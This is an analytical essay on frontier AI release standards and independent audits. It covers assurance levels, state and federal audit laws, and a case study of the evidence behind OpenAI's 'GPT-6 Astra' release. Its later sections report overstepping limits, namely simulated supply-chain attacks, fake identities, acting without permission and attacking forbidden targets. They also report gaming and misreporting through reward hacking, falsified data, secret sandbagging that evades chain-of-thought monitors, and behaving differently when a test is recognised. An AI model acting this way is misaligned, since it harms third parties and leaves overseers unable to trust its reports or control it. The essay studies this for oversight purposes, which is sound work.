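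Some of the gaps have narrowed since 2025. Anthropic now assesses residual risk in absolute terms. OpenAI says in its Governance Framework that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But OpenAI's published tiers still describe capabilities, so readers cannot tell what probability of harm would make a release unacceptable.

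Company frameworks contain useful practices that the existing standards lack, so copying the standards would not be enough. Ziosi and colleagues found that general risk standards rarely provide for outside testing of a product and do not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents. The standards also rarely include the frameworks' early-warning tests, where a first check that takes few resources shows whether a model needs a longer examination. Some developers give a model extra tools during testing to see what users might later build with it, and Ziosi and colleagues found no precedent for this in AI risk standards.

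### What a release standard would have to specify

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes a way to connect test results to the level of risk a company will tolerate. The company first sets a maximum probability for a given severity of harm. It then chooses one measure of how dangerous the model is and another of how well the safeguards work. If the danger measure reaches its threshold, the safeguard measure must reach a matching threshold, or the company pauses development or release.

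Some invented figures show how this would work for Model X. Suppose the standard lets a model add at most 0.001 successful biological weapons a year, or one every thousand years. Under the earlier assumption about laboratory success, the model without safeguards raises a novice's chance of obtaining a weapon from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. If 100 novices a year tried, it would add 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 weapons a year. To meet the limit, the safeguards would have to stop all but 1 in 200 attempts.

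The standard would then have to specify a test that can show that fewer than 1 in 200 attempts succeed. To establish this with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 600 independent attempts without a success. The company's actual result, three successes in 500 hours, can't be compared with the limit because the company counted hours, not attempts.

The weak point is the number of people who would try, because nobody has good data on it. If it were 1,000 instead of 100, the safeguards could be allowed to let through only 1 attempt in 2,000. A standard could require companies to publish a range, give their reasons and apply the limit to the pessimistic end, since demanding a precise figure might encourage them to invent one. Critics could then dispute a particular assumption, which is difficult when a company says only that the remaining risk is "acceptable".

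A release standard would also need rules for the decision itself, and Ziosi and colleagues recommend several that an auditor could check. Companies should set their options beforehand, such as releasing the model, strengthening its safeguards, withholding it or stopping development. They should assess risk both before and after safeguards are in place, and record who took part in the decision, how outside experts influenced it and how the company dealt with insufficient evidence.

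Parts of such a standard are being developed, though mostly as research and industry guidance. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members, who are AI developers, are working on standardised ways to assess capabilities and on methods to test whether safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues, who include staff of the AI Standards Hub and the Standards Council of Canada, wrote recommendations for future standards on frontier AI. The forum also lists acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit as unfinished work, and says that settling them requires public discussion and a wide range of stakeholders. Engineers can agree on how to count successful attacks on Model X, but somebody with authority to accept the risk for the public would have to decide on the limit of 0.001 weapons a year.

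## Independent audits of developers and their release decisions

A limit on risk is of little use to the public if only the company can tell whether a model meets it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Most outside assessors work from public information and public products. When a developer shares more, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the assessment's timing, its scope and what becomes public. For example, the developer of Model X could invite testers for a week, learn that they had broken its filters, and publish only that outside experts had taken part.

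In other industries, independent auditors read confidential records and publish a conclusion that outsiders can use. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to do this for frontier AI, so that the public need not depend on companies "grading their own homework" or on governments to supply all the expertise. Publishing everything would not be an adequate substitute, because a full description of a model's filters would help attackers get around them, and few readers could interpret the raw test data.

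Under this proposal, auditors would verify a company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of these social harms.

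The auditors would also examine the whole organisation. An audit of a model's public version could be accurate and still mislead readers if the company's researchers were using a more capable version with no filters. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, because the auditor treats one part of the company's activity as the whole.

Some of the paper's contributors work at organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and might get more work if audits became common. But the paper openly describes what a cheap audit would miss. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an auditor's conclusion.

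### Four levels of assurance

An **AAL-1** audit provides limited assurance. It usually takes a few weeks and focuses on one system. The auditors send requests to several versions of the model, read its written reasoning, and switch its filters on and off. The company gives them an overview of its safeguards and a small amount of other non-public information, and they interview a few key staff. These audits can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents.

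The auditors take the company's word for almost everything else. If the developer of Model X said its staff had spent 500 hours attacking the filters, they would normally accept the figure. They might conclude only that they found no evidence of a particular ability in three weeks. Brundage and colleagues report that some recent assessments reach this level, though auditors in other fields might not call such brief work an audit.

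**AAL-2** provides moderate assurance. The auditors work for months and base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see more of the model's workings, including the numerical scores behind its choice of words. They also get samples of its logs, records of how the company used its computing power, safety cases, decision records and reports of past incidents, and can interview staff across the company.

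For Model X, auditors could repeat part of the biology trial, confirm that customers were using the version that had been tested, and ask the executive who approved the release what she had read beforehand. This should expose careless work and selective reporting. The auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving them, so they could miss a training run the company had concealed.

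At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, the lead auditor works with the company for several years and can examine any model, process or decision. Auditors get full access to the models' weights, monitor deployments continuously, and review major training runs and releases as they happen. They also account for the company's computing power, so a large undisclosed training run would show up as missing compute. An auditor at this level would know about Model X long before its launch. A company could still deceive the auditors if it corrupted the monitoring equipment or if several parties colluded.

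At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, the auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, check the hardware for tampering, use logs that reveal any alteration, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who report hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Even at this level, the auditors could miss a compromised chip supply chain or a new method of evasion.

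The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The second group might include, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system no more than three months behind the state of the art. In January 2026, the paper projected that AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. It also suggested that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though both dates were uncertain.

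The cost estimates for these audits are also very uncertain: $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

Giving auditors access would require safeguards against leaks. Auditors could work on the company's premises or use computers that the company monitors. They could also use a secure computing environment in which the auditor cannot copy the model and the company cannot see the auditor's tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

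A higher assurance level makes the auditor's conclusion more certain but doesn't make the company's safety rules stricter. An AAL-4 team could establish almost beyond doubt that a company had followed its framework, even if that framework was reckless. Brundage and colleagues therefore say that auditors need meaningful standards to apply, which frontier AI mostly lacks.

### When a weak framework passes

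Suppose two companies have similar models, and each hires equally skilled attackers for 500 hours. Company A's framework permits release if the attackers succeed fewer than 50 times. They succeed 41 times, the designated executive approves the release, and the company releases its model. Company B's framework permits release only if the attackers succeed fewer than three times. They succeed three times, and Company B releases its model anyway.

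An auditor who checks each company against its own framework will pass Company A and fail Company B, even though attackers broke A's safeguards far more often. Company B could have passed by writing a laxer framework. To avoid this result, the auditor needs either a criterion from outside the company or the authority to judge whether the company's own criterion is good enough.

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that independent parties carry out the narrower check, a compliance review. These reviews could make companies more likely to keep their commitments and reassure people inside and outside the company. A board, for example, may have no other way to learn that a team skipped a test. The drawbacks are cost, the risk that sensitive information leaks, and damage to the company's reputation. Homewood and colleagues think practices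 from other industries can reduce these problems but not remove them.

The paper sets out six design questions, with a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer to each. For Model X, the choices could make the following differences:

- **Who conducts the review?** An accounting firm would be good at tracing signatures and dates. A group that tests AI models would be better at noticing that the 500 hours of attacks were half-hearted.
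- **What can the reviewer use?** Documents would show that an executive approved the release. In an interview, it might emerge that she never saw the biology results.
- **How does the reviewer assess compliance?** A simple pass or fail is easy to understand but treats a late form and a missing safeguard alike. Grading each commitment would separate them.
- **What becomes public?** A one-line statement of compliance protects secrets, while a list of departures from the framework lets outsiders judge how serious they were.
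- **What happens to the findings?** They could go to the board for information, or the company could agree beforehand to hold the release until it had fixed the problem.
- **When does the review take place?** A review before the launch can still change the decision. An annual review costs less, but can only find out later that the decision was wrong.

With this narrower scope, the reviewer doesn't have to decide how many successful attacks society should tolerate, and the company has little basis for objecting to a criterion it wrote. But the method works poorly when a framework is vague. If a company promises to keep risk at "acceptable levels", the reviewer must either decide what is acceptable, which goes beyond a compliance review, or confirm only that the company made that decision.

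### Illinois requires an annual audit

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that makes independent audits of AI developers compulsory in Illinois. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. The bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

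Illinois's frontier AI law takes effect at the start of 2027, but its audits do not begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency. That section closely follows California's SB 53, so the auditor checks that the framework covers the same ten topics and that the company kept to it. The law doesn't require the auditor to test a model, so DLA Piper's (2026) description of these audits as audits of AI models could give the wrong impression.

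Company A would pass because its framework describes how it sets thresholds and reviews safeguards before a release, and the company followed that process. The law sets no limit that fifty successful attacks would exceed.

The auditor must go beyond checking whether the company kept its promises in one respect, by giving a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls in the report. This includes whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. An auditor could report that the safety chief at Company A has no power to delay a launch. This might reveal poor governance, but it would not change the limit of fifty.

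The Illinois law also requires the auditor to:

- state whether the company has "substantially complied";
- describe and explain any material departures, and recommend improvements;
- describe the methods and the information the auditor reviewed;
- name the people who took part and disclose any conflicts of interest.

The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill* reports that legislators clarified the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information after hearing concerns from Anthropic and others.

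Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. They may ask for access to the report, but even then the company may keep its permitted redactions. If Company B redacted the number of successful attacks as a security secret, officials might know that it had departed from its framework but not by how much.

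A bad audit report does not automatically lead to a penalty. The Attorney General can sue a company that fails to have an audit or follow its framework, and seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. An auditor's finding would give the state good evidence against Company B. But if Company B released its model in February and was audited in December, customers would have used the model for ten months before the auditor reported the breach.

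### California regulates auditors but orders no audits

On 9 September 2026, California's governor approved two laws on AI auditing. Neither requires a developer to be audited.

California's SB 813 creates a public designation, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (final text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for designation and the procedure for withdrawing it. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers their technical skill, independence and management of conflicts of interest. Designated organisations report their methods to the agency and the legislature each year.

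The law explicitly does not require companies to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit before releasing a model. The main legal benefit of an audit would come later, in court. If someone sued over harm from Model X, the fact that the developer had undergone an audit following a standard identified under the law would be relevant evidence, but would not decide the case.

Earlier versions of SB 813 offered companies more but also required more of them. One would have let the Attorney General appoint private bodies to certify models as safe. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the developer of a certified model would then have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to rebut that presumption. A later version would have created a state commission to write two sets of audit standards. The California State Assembly analysis describes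 one set for compliance with California law and a more demanding one for systems that substantially exceeded it. An auditor could have used such standards to judge whether a limit of fifty successful attacks was poor practice. The final law instead leaves the agency to identify and consider existing standards, in consultation with working groups.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers, and the public can report misconduct by them. The state can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the matter to the Attorney General.

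AB 1405 also bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have banned them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. The law can remove a dishonest auditor from the market, but an honest one could still give Company A a clean report if the company had asked the auditor to check only whether it followed its own framework.

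A company that wanted a harder test could get one in California, where a designated organisation must know how to assess the risk from a model as well as the company's paperwork. Company A has little reason to ask for one. MLex (2026) expects other states to pass laws similar to these two next year.

### The FRONTIER Act would have outsiders judge adequacy

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses the problem of weak frameworks more directly than the other American proposals. The bill, whose text is dated 22 July and lists Representative Jay Obernolte as sponsor, contains two separate checks. MLex reported on 10 September that federal AI legislation remained stalled.

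A developer would have to arrange an annual compliance audit if, over the past three years, it had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Much as in Illinois, the auditor would check whether the company had substantially followed its own framework. Unlike in Illinois, a federal official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them every year. Company A would therefore pass unless those requirements ruled out its limit of fifty.

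Developers that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation. It would assess whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate, including for models that only employees use. It could fail Company A even if the company had fully followed its framework.

The bill's criterion is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose Model X adds one successful biological weapon every thousand years, killing 100,000 people on average, which is 100 expected deaths a year. If the model's contribution to medicine saves 300 lives a year, it passes on these figures. It would fail if weaker safeguards raised expected deaths to 400 a year.

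This resembles the comparison of benefits and risks at the end of Anthropic's Risk Reports, except that someone outside the company would judge the answer. Both have the weakness that benefits are at least as hard to estimate as risks. The version with 400 expected deaths would pass if the company persuaded the verifiers that the model saved 500 lives.

At least every six months, the verifiers would send a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to describe how it would respond to the recommendations, and the verifiers would then have seven days to state whether that response was adequate. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the verifiers would have to report that within seven days. The company would publish a summary and a redacted report, but federal officials could demand the full version, a power Illinois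 officials do not have.

The verifiers could not block a release. If they found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A risk that was unacceptable but not imminent would lead to recommendations and publicity. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but its list of violations does not include rejecting a recommended fix. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules could close this gap.

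Verifiers could also lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and the company had ignored their advice. But the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, because an injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations might accept the work without some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but this much protection would make the public depend heavily on the Under Secretary to notice careless verifiers before a disaster.

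### Auditors and evaluators by promise

Companies have also promised outside scrutiny that Congress has not required. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. A signatory would face no penalty under the accord if it asked its auditor to check only whether the company had followed its own framework.

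Earlier that month Dario Amodei had called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. An evaluator working inside a company could hear about Model X during training and see how managers reacted to the biology trial, while an annual auditor would have to reconstruct those events from records.

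This kind of access could bring some of the benefits of AAL-3, but it does not give an evaluator a standard for judging a release or the authority to block one. An evaluator embedded at Company A could tell its managers that fifty successful attacks are too many, and they could reply that the company's framework allows that number. The evaluator's opinion would matter more if the company had agreed to publish it or to respond to it before releasing the model.

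The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Criterion | Who checks | What can follow a bad finding | Could Company A pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The law's ten topics and the company's own framework | A third party that the company hires | A redacted public report, and a lawsuit over the breach | Yes |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Depends on the audit the company chooses | Registered auditors, some with a state designation | Possible use as evidence in court | Yes, or it could skip the audit |
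| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The company's own framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | A third party that the company hires | A redacted public report, and daily penalties for the breach | Yes, unless the minimum requirements exclude its limit |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | A federally licensed organisation that the company hires | Recommended fixes, and possible suspension if the risk is imminent | Not if the verifiers find the risk too high |
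| White House Accord | None that anyone can enforce | An external auditor | No legal penalty under the accord | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | None that binds the company | Outsiders working inside the company | Whatever the company has agreed to | Yes |

### How much freedom companies and auditors should have

There is a reasonable case for letting companies choose how they are audited. Nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier developer, and a law that prescribed one method could keep it in use after it had stopped working. A company that publishes its models' weights needs a different audit from one that sells access through its own servers. If companies can choose among auditors with different methods, everyone can learn which methods find real problems. Brundage and colleagues share part of this concern, warning that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind the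 industry.

This argument supports leaving the audit methods open better than it supports leaving open the question the auditor has to answer. If Company A may restrict its auditor to checking compliance, competition among auditors will not reveal that the company's limit is too high. Under the FRONTIER Act, verification organisations would propose their own tests and update them as models change, but each would have to answer the same question about benefits and catastrophic risk. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to define their own measures, not just validate the ones a company has selected.

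A harder objection is that too few people may be able to do this work. A full audit of Model X would need specialists in biology, computer security, machine learning and corporate governance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia or subcontract parts of the work, and one condition of their plan is that auditing capacity grows rapidly. They also describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult today.

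Audit methods are also uncertain. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed standards of that kind, but Bengio and colleagues found no standardised audit for company safety frameworks.

The FRONTIER Act makes some allowance for a shortage of auditors. Developers would not have to hire a licensed verifier until at least a year after the first licence went to an organisation able to take on a client. Congress would also receive an annual report on how many verifiers existed and whether they could meet demand. The Illinois deadline, by contrast, does not depend on the supply of auditors.

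A shortage would probably push companies towards the narrower kind of audit. Illinois lets an auditor show competence by contracting with technical experts in frontier safety, so a general audit firm could qualify by bringing in a few. Such a firm could quickly learn to check whether Company B broke its own rule, but judging whether Company A's rule was safe would take much rarer skills.

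## Whether the developer's own evidence is enough to justify a release

Even a skilled auditor can't judge a release well if the tests behind it are poor. Outsiders can examine the tests behind OpenAI's September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra, because the company published much of its evidence in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card also includes results from outside testers, not all of which support OpenAI's conclusions.

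OpenAI rated Astra on the three kinds of risk in its Preparedness Framework: Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical weapons, and below High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before, so most of the argument for the release concerned cyberattacks.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human guidance, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. A model also gets this rating if, given only a general goal and no further human guidance, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets.

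On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, because its early test results were so strong, though it did not claim that the model had reached it. OpenAI therefore paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and set up monitoring wherever the model could act through software tools. If OpenAI had waited for proof, several weeks of development would have gone ahead under the old controls.

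OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence the company had by 1 September that Astra could exploit software flaws. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

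OpenAI's security experts also set Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts could step in for safety but not offer ideas. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours. Its first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, and the experts then realised that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours.

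A test that ended after one day would have recorded a failure on the browser. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found the same problem more generally, with testers measuring greater ability when they let a model use more computing power.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got a less clear result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, states that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Someone with only Irregular's results could have argued that Astra fell short of a threshold about well-defended systems. OpenAI also had its own experts' results, and chose the more cautious rating. It still had to use judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" such systems and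 the published account of the experts' work describes two.

### The argument for releasing Astra

To release a Critical model, OpenAI needed safeguards against customers who misuse it and against harmful actions that nobody asked it to take.

To test for misuse, OpenAI gave the models requests designed to trick them into helping with cyberattacks. Without the extra filters that protect the public product, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Four outside companies then attacked the model with its filters on, and none found a weakness that was serious by OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new ways to get help with cyberattacks, and the company added protections against them.

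To test for unrequested actions, OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking exercises with an easier but forbidden target nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target 55.4 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval.

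These results are evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, but weaker evidence that it is safe enough to release, because it can also do more damage when it misbehaves. If a new model misbehaves half as often but causes three times as much harm each time, expected harm per task rises by half. Total expected harm also grows with the number of tasks. At Astra's rate in the replay, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags.

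One important test result counted against the release. OpenAI's monitors look for misbehaviour partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide what they were doing. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret.

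OpenAI reported this decline in its short *Safety overview* (2026), but argued that Astra was still less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. It also found no sign that Astra could hide long chains of reasoning inside innocent-looking text. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on tests of Astra's behaviour, which become less reliable if the model can conceal its reasons for behaving well.

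The public evidence is a summary of an internal report that OpenAI has kept confidential, partly because publishing it would help attackers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Outside testers supplied evidence but had no vote on the decision.

OpenAI released Astra in stages, giving a limited set of organisations access on 3 September and planning to add paying ChatGPT customers and software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the most powerful cyber functions. OpenAI also planned a version with looser limits, Daybreak Blue, for vetted security workers. In tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to build a demonstration attack under the standard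 safeguards and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. The release therefore depended heavily on OpenAI's ability to tell defenders from attackers.

The company added a monitor that can pause or stop Astra when it appears to exceed a user's instructions. The company warned that harm could occur before the monitor reacted, and that the monitor could not automatically pause some requests from other companies' software. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

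If OpenAI had skipped one of these safeguards, California could have sought a penalty where the omission also broke the binding Governance Framework or made a public statement misleading.

### What five sets of rules require for such a release

| Rule or standard | Evidence required | Test result that would rule out release | Status when OpenAI released Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability tests, and safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient | No fixed result | Voluntary, in use |
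| California's SB 53 | A published summary of the risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played | None | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | State-of-the-art tests, usually by independent evaluators as well, and a report with sample results, reasons and safety margins | A result that makes the risk unacceptable under the company's own criteria | Voluntary code, in use; the Commission could enforce the underlying duties |
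| ISO/IEC 42001 | Records of a risk assessment against the company's own criteria | None set by the standard | Voluntary certificate, available |
| Illinois-type audit | An auditor's findings on internal controls and on whether the company followed its framework, without a required test of the model | None | Not yet in force: the law starts in 2027 and audits in 2028 |

SB 53 gives the public the earliest view of the evidence, because the developer must publish a summary by release day. An Illinois auditor might not compare OpenAI's account with its internal records until months later.

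The EU's Code requires the most evidence. For a model on the EU market, OpenAI has to give the AI Office its safety margins and the conditions under which its safety argument would fail. The AI Office might therefore know what result would have made OpenAI hold Astra back, which readers can't learn from the system card.

### What the British institute found

AISI tested whether Astra would attack outsiders while trying to solve an assigned problem. It gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet and every other system, so Astra could not reach anything real.

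In some runs Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, trying to reach its goal by corrupting software that other people rely on. It offered harmful code to simulated open-source projects and invented identities to win their developers' trust. Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly.

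Clear instructions therefore made a large difference, but Astra's failures were not simply due to overlooking its limits. In a group of runs chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, its written reasoning always addressed what it was allowed to do. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81 percent), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 percent).

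On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, AISI reported that Astra overstepped its limits in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In OpenAI's own test, Astra had done far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tests used a hard hacking exercise, but OpenAI put the forbidden target inside the testing system, whereas AISI put it on a simulated internet. Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of target without learning the broader rule. OpenAI had cautioned that a score of zero in its test did not establish how Astra would behave elsewhere.

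AISI's results have a different weakness, because AISI could not yet tell whether Astra attacked outsiders only when it had worked out that they weren't real. If so, the 60 runs are much less worrying. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the exercise might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. But AISI also noted that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted, so a model's belief that nothing is real offers little protection.

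AISI also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research and found no case of it. In separate tests, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports OpenAI's own finding that Astra would be harder to monitor. AISI ran out of time to check whether Astra could evade monitors during long tasks, and made no claim about how well monitoring works overall.

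Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had even less time. It had a nearly final version of Astra for three days and could see the model's reasoning on two of those days. The EU's Code suggests 20 business days. In one of Apollo's exercises, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100.

Apollo concluded that the low rates, though they look like a great improvement, were not substantial evidence about Astra's real tendencies in either direction. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in about half of Apollo's samples. The large number of runs makes the figure for Astra precise, but more runs of the same exercise would not have solved this problem, since the model could recognise the test in those too.

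OpenAI tried to deal with this problem in its replay of employees' tasks by removing every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test. Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The check is useful, but it can't remove cases in which a model suspected a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### How METR got three answers from one set of tests

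An outside tester can have good access and still find that its method no longer works. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

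METR had to decide how to score the attempts in which the model had cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

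The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. The middle estimate is so uncertain because METR was left with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the calculation.

None of the three ways of counting cheating is right for every purpose. Counting it as failure is right for measuring how much honest work the model can do, but may be wrong for assessing dangerous abilities, since breaking into the scoring system can itself take skill. If a law had banned models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been allowed under METR's usual method and banned under the other two.

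METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. The independent opinion therefore rested partly on the developer's own evidence.

METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information, and the review did not lead it to change its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

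OpenAI faced a similar scoring problem with Astra's biology tests, because the model refused many questions. Astra scored 63 percent on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI's warning threshold was 80 percent, the score of a panel of experts. When the company counted every refusal as correct, on the cautious assumption that the model knew the answer, the score rose to 90 percent.

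Astra passed the warning mark on three of four tests for the High level when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, and on two using the raw scores. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra's biological abilities, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give Astra about 86 percent on OpenAI's 60 questions. Counting refusals as correct was a cautious choice because it made Astra look more dangerous. METR's usual treatment of cheating, by contrast, gives the lowest estimate of what a model can do.

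### Judgement or fixed pass marks

OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it published no formula for deciding whether Astra's safeguards were good enough. Someone checking the release can confirm that the experts ran their tests and that leadership approved the safeguards, but would find it much harder to show that leadership was wrong to approve them, because OpenAI did not say beforehand how much Astra's behaviour had to improve to make up for weaker monitoring. If Astra had attacked the forbidden target in 5 percent of tests, OpenAI could have called that a large improvement on 55 percent and given the same justification for releasing it.

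Companies have a good argument that fixed pass marks would be worse. Anthropic dropped some of its own because test methods went out of date, and Astra's tests had several problems that a fixed mark would not have caught. Its 100 percent score on ExploitBench came partly from flaws the model remembered. OpenAI also retired a test in which the model had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. A label left in the test's software had let some earlier versions of Astra work out that exactly one answer was right. A company could meet a fixed mark on such a test without learning anything about the danger.

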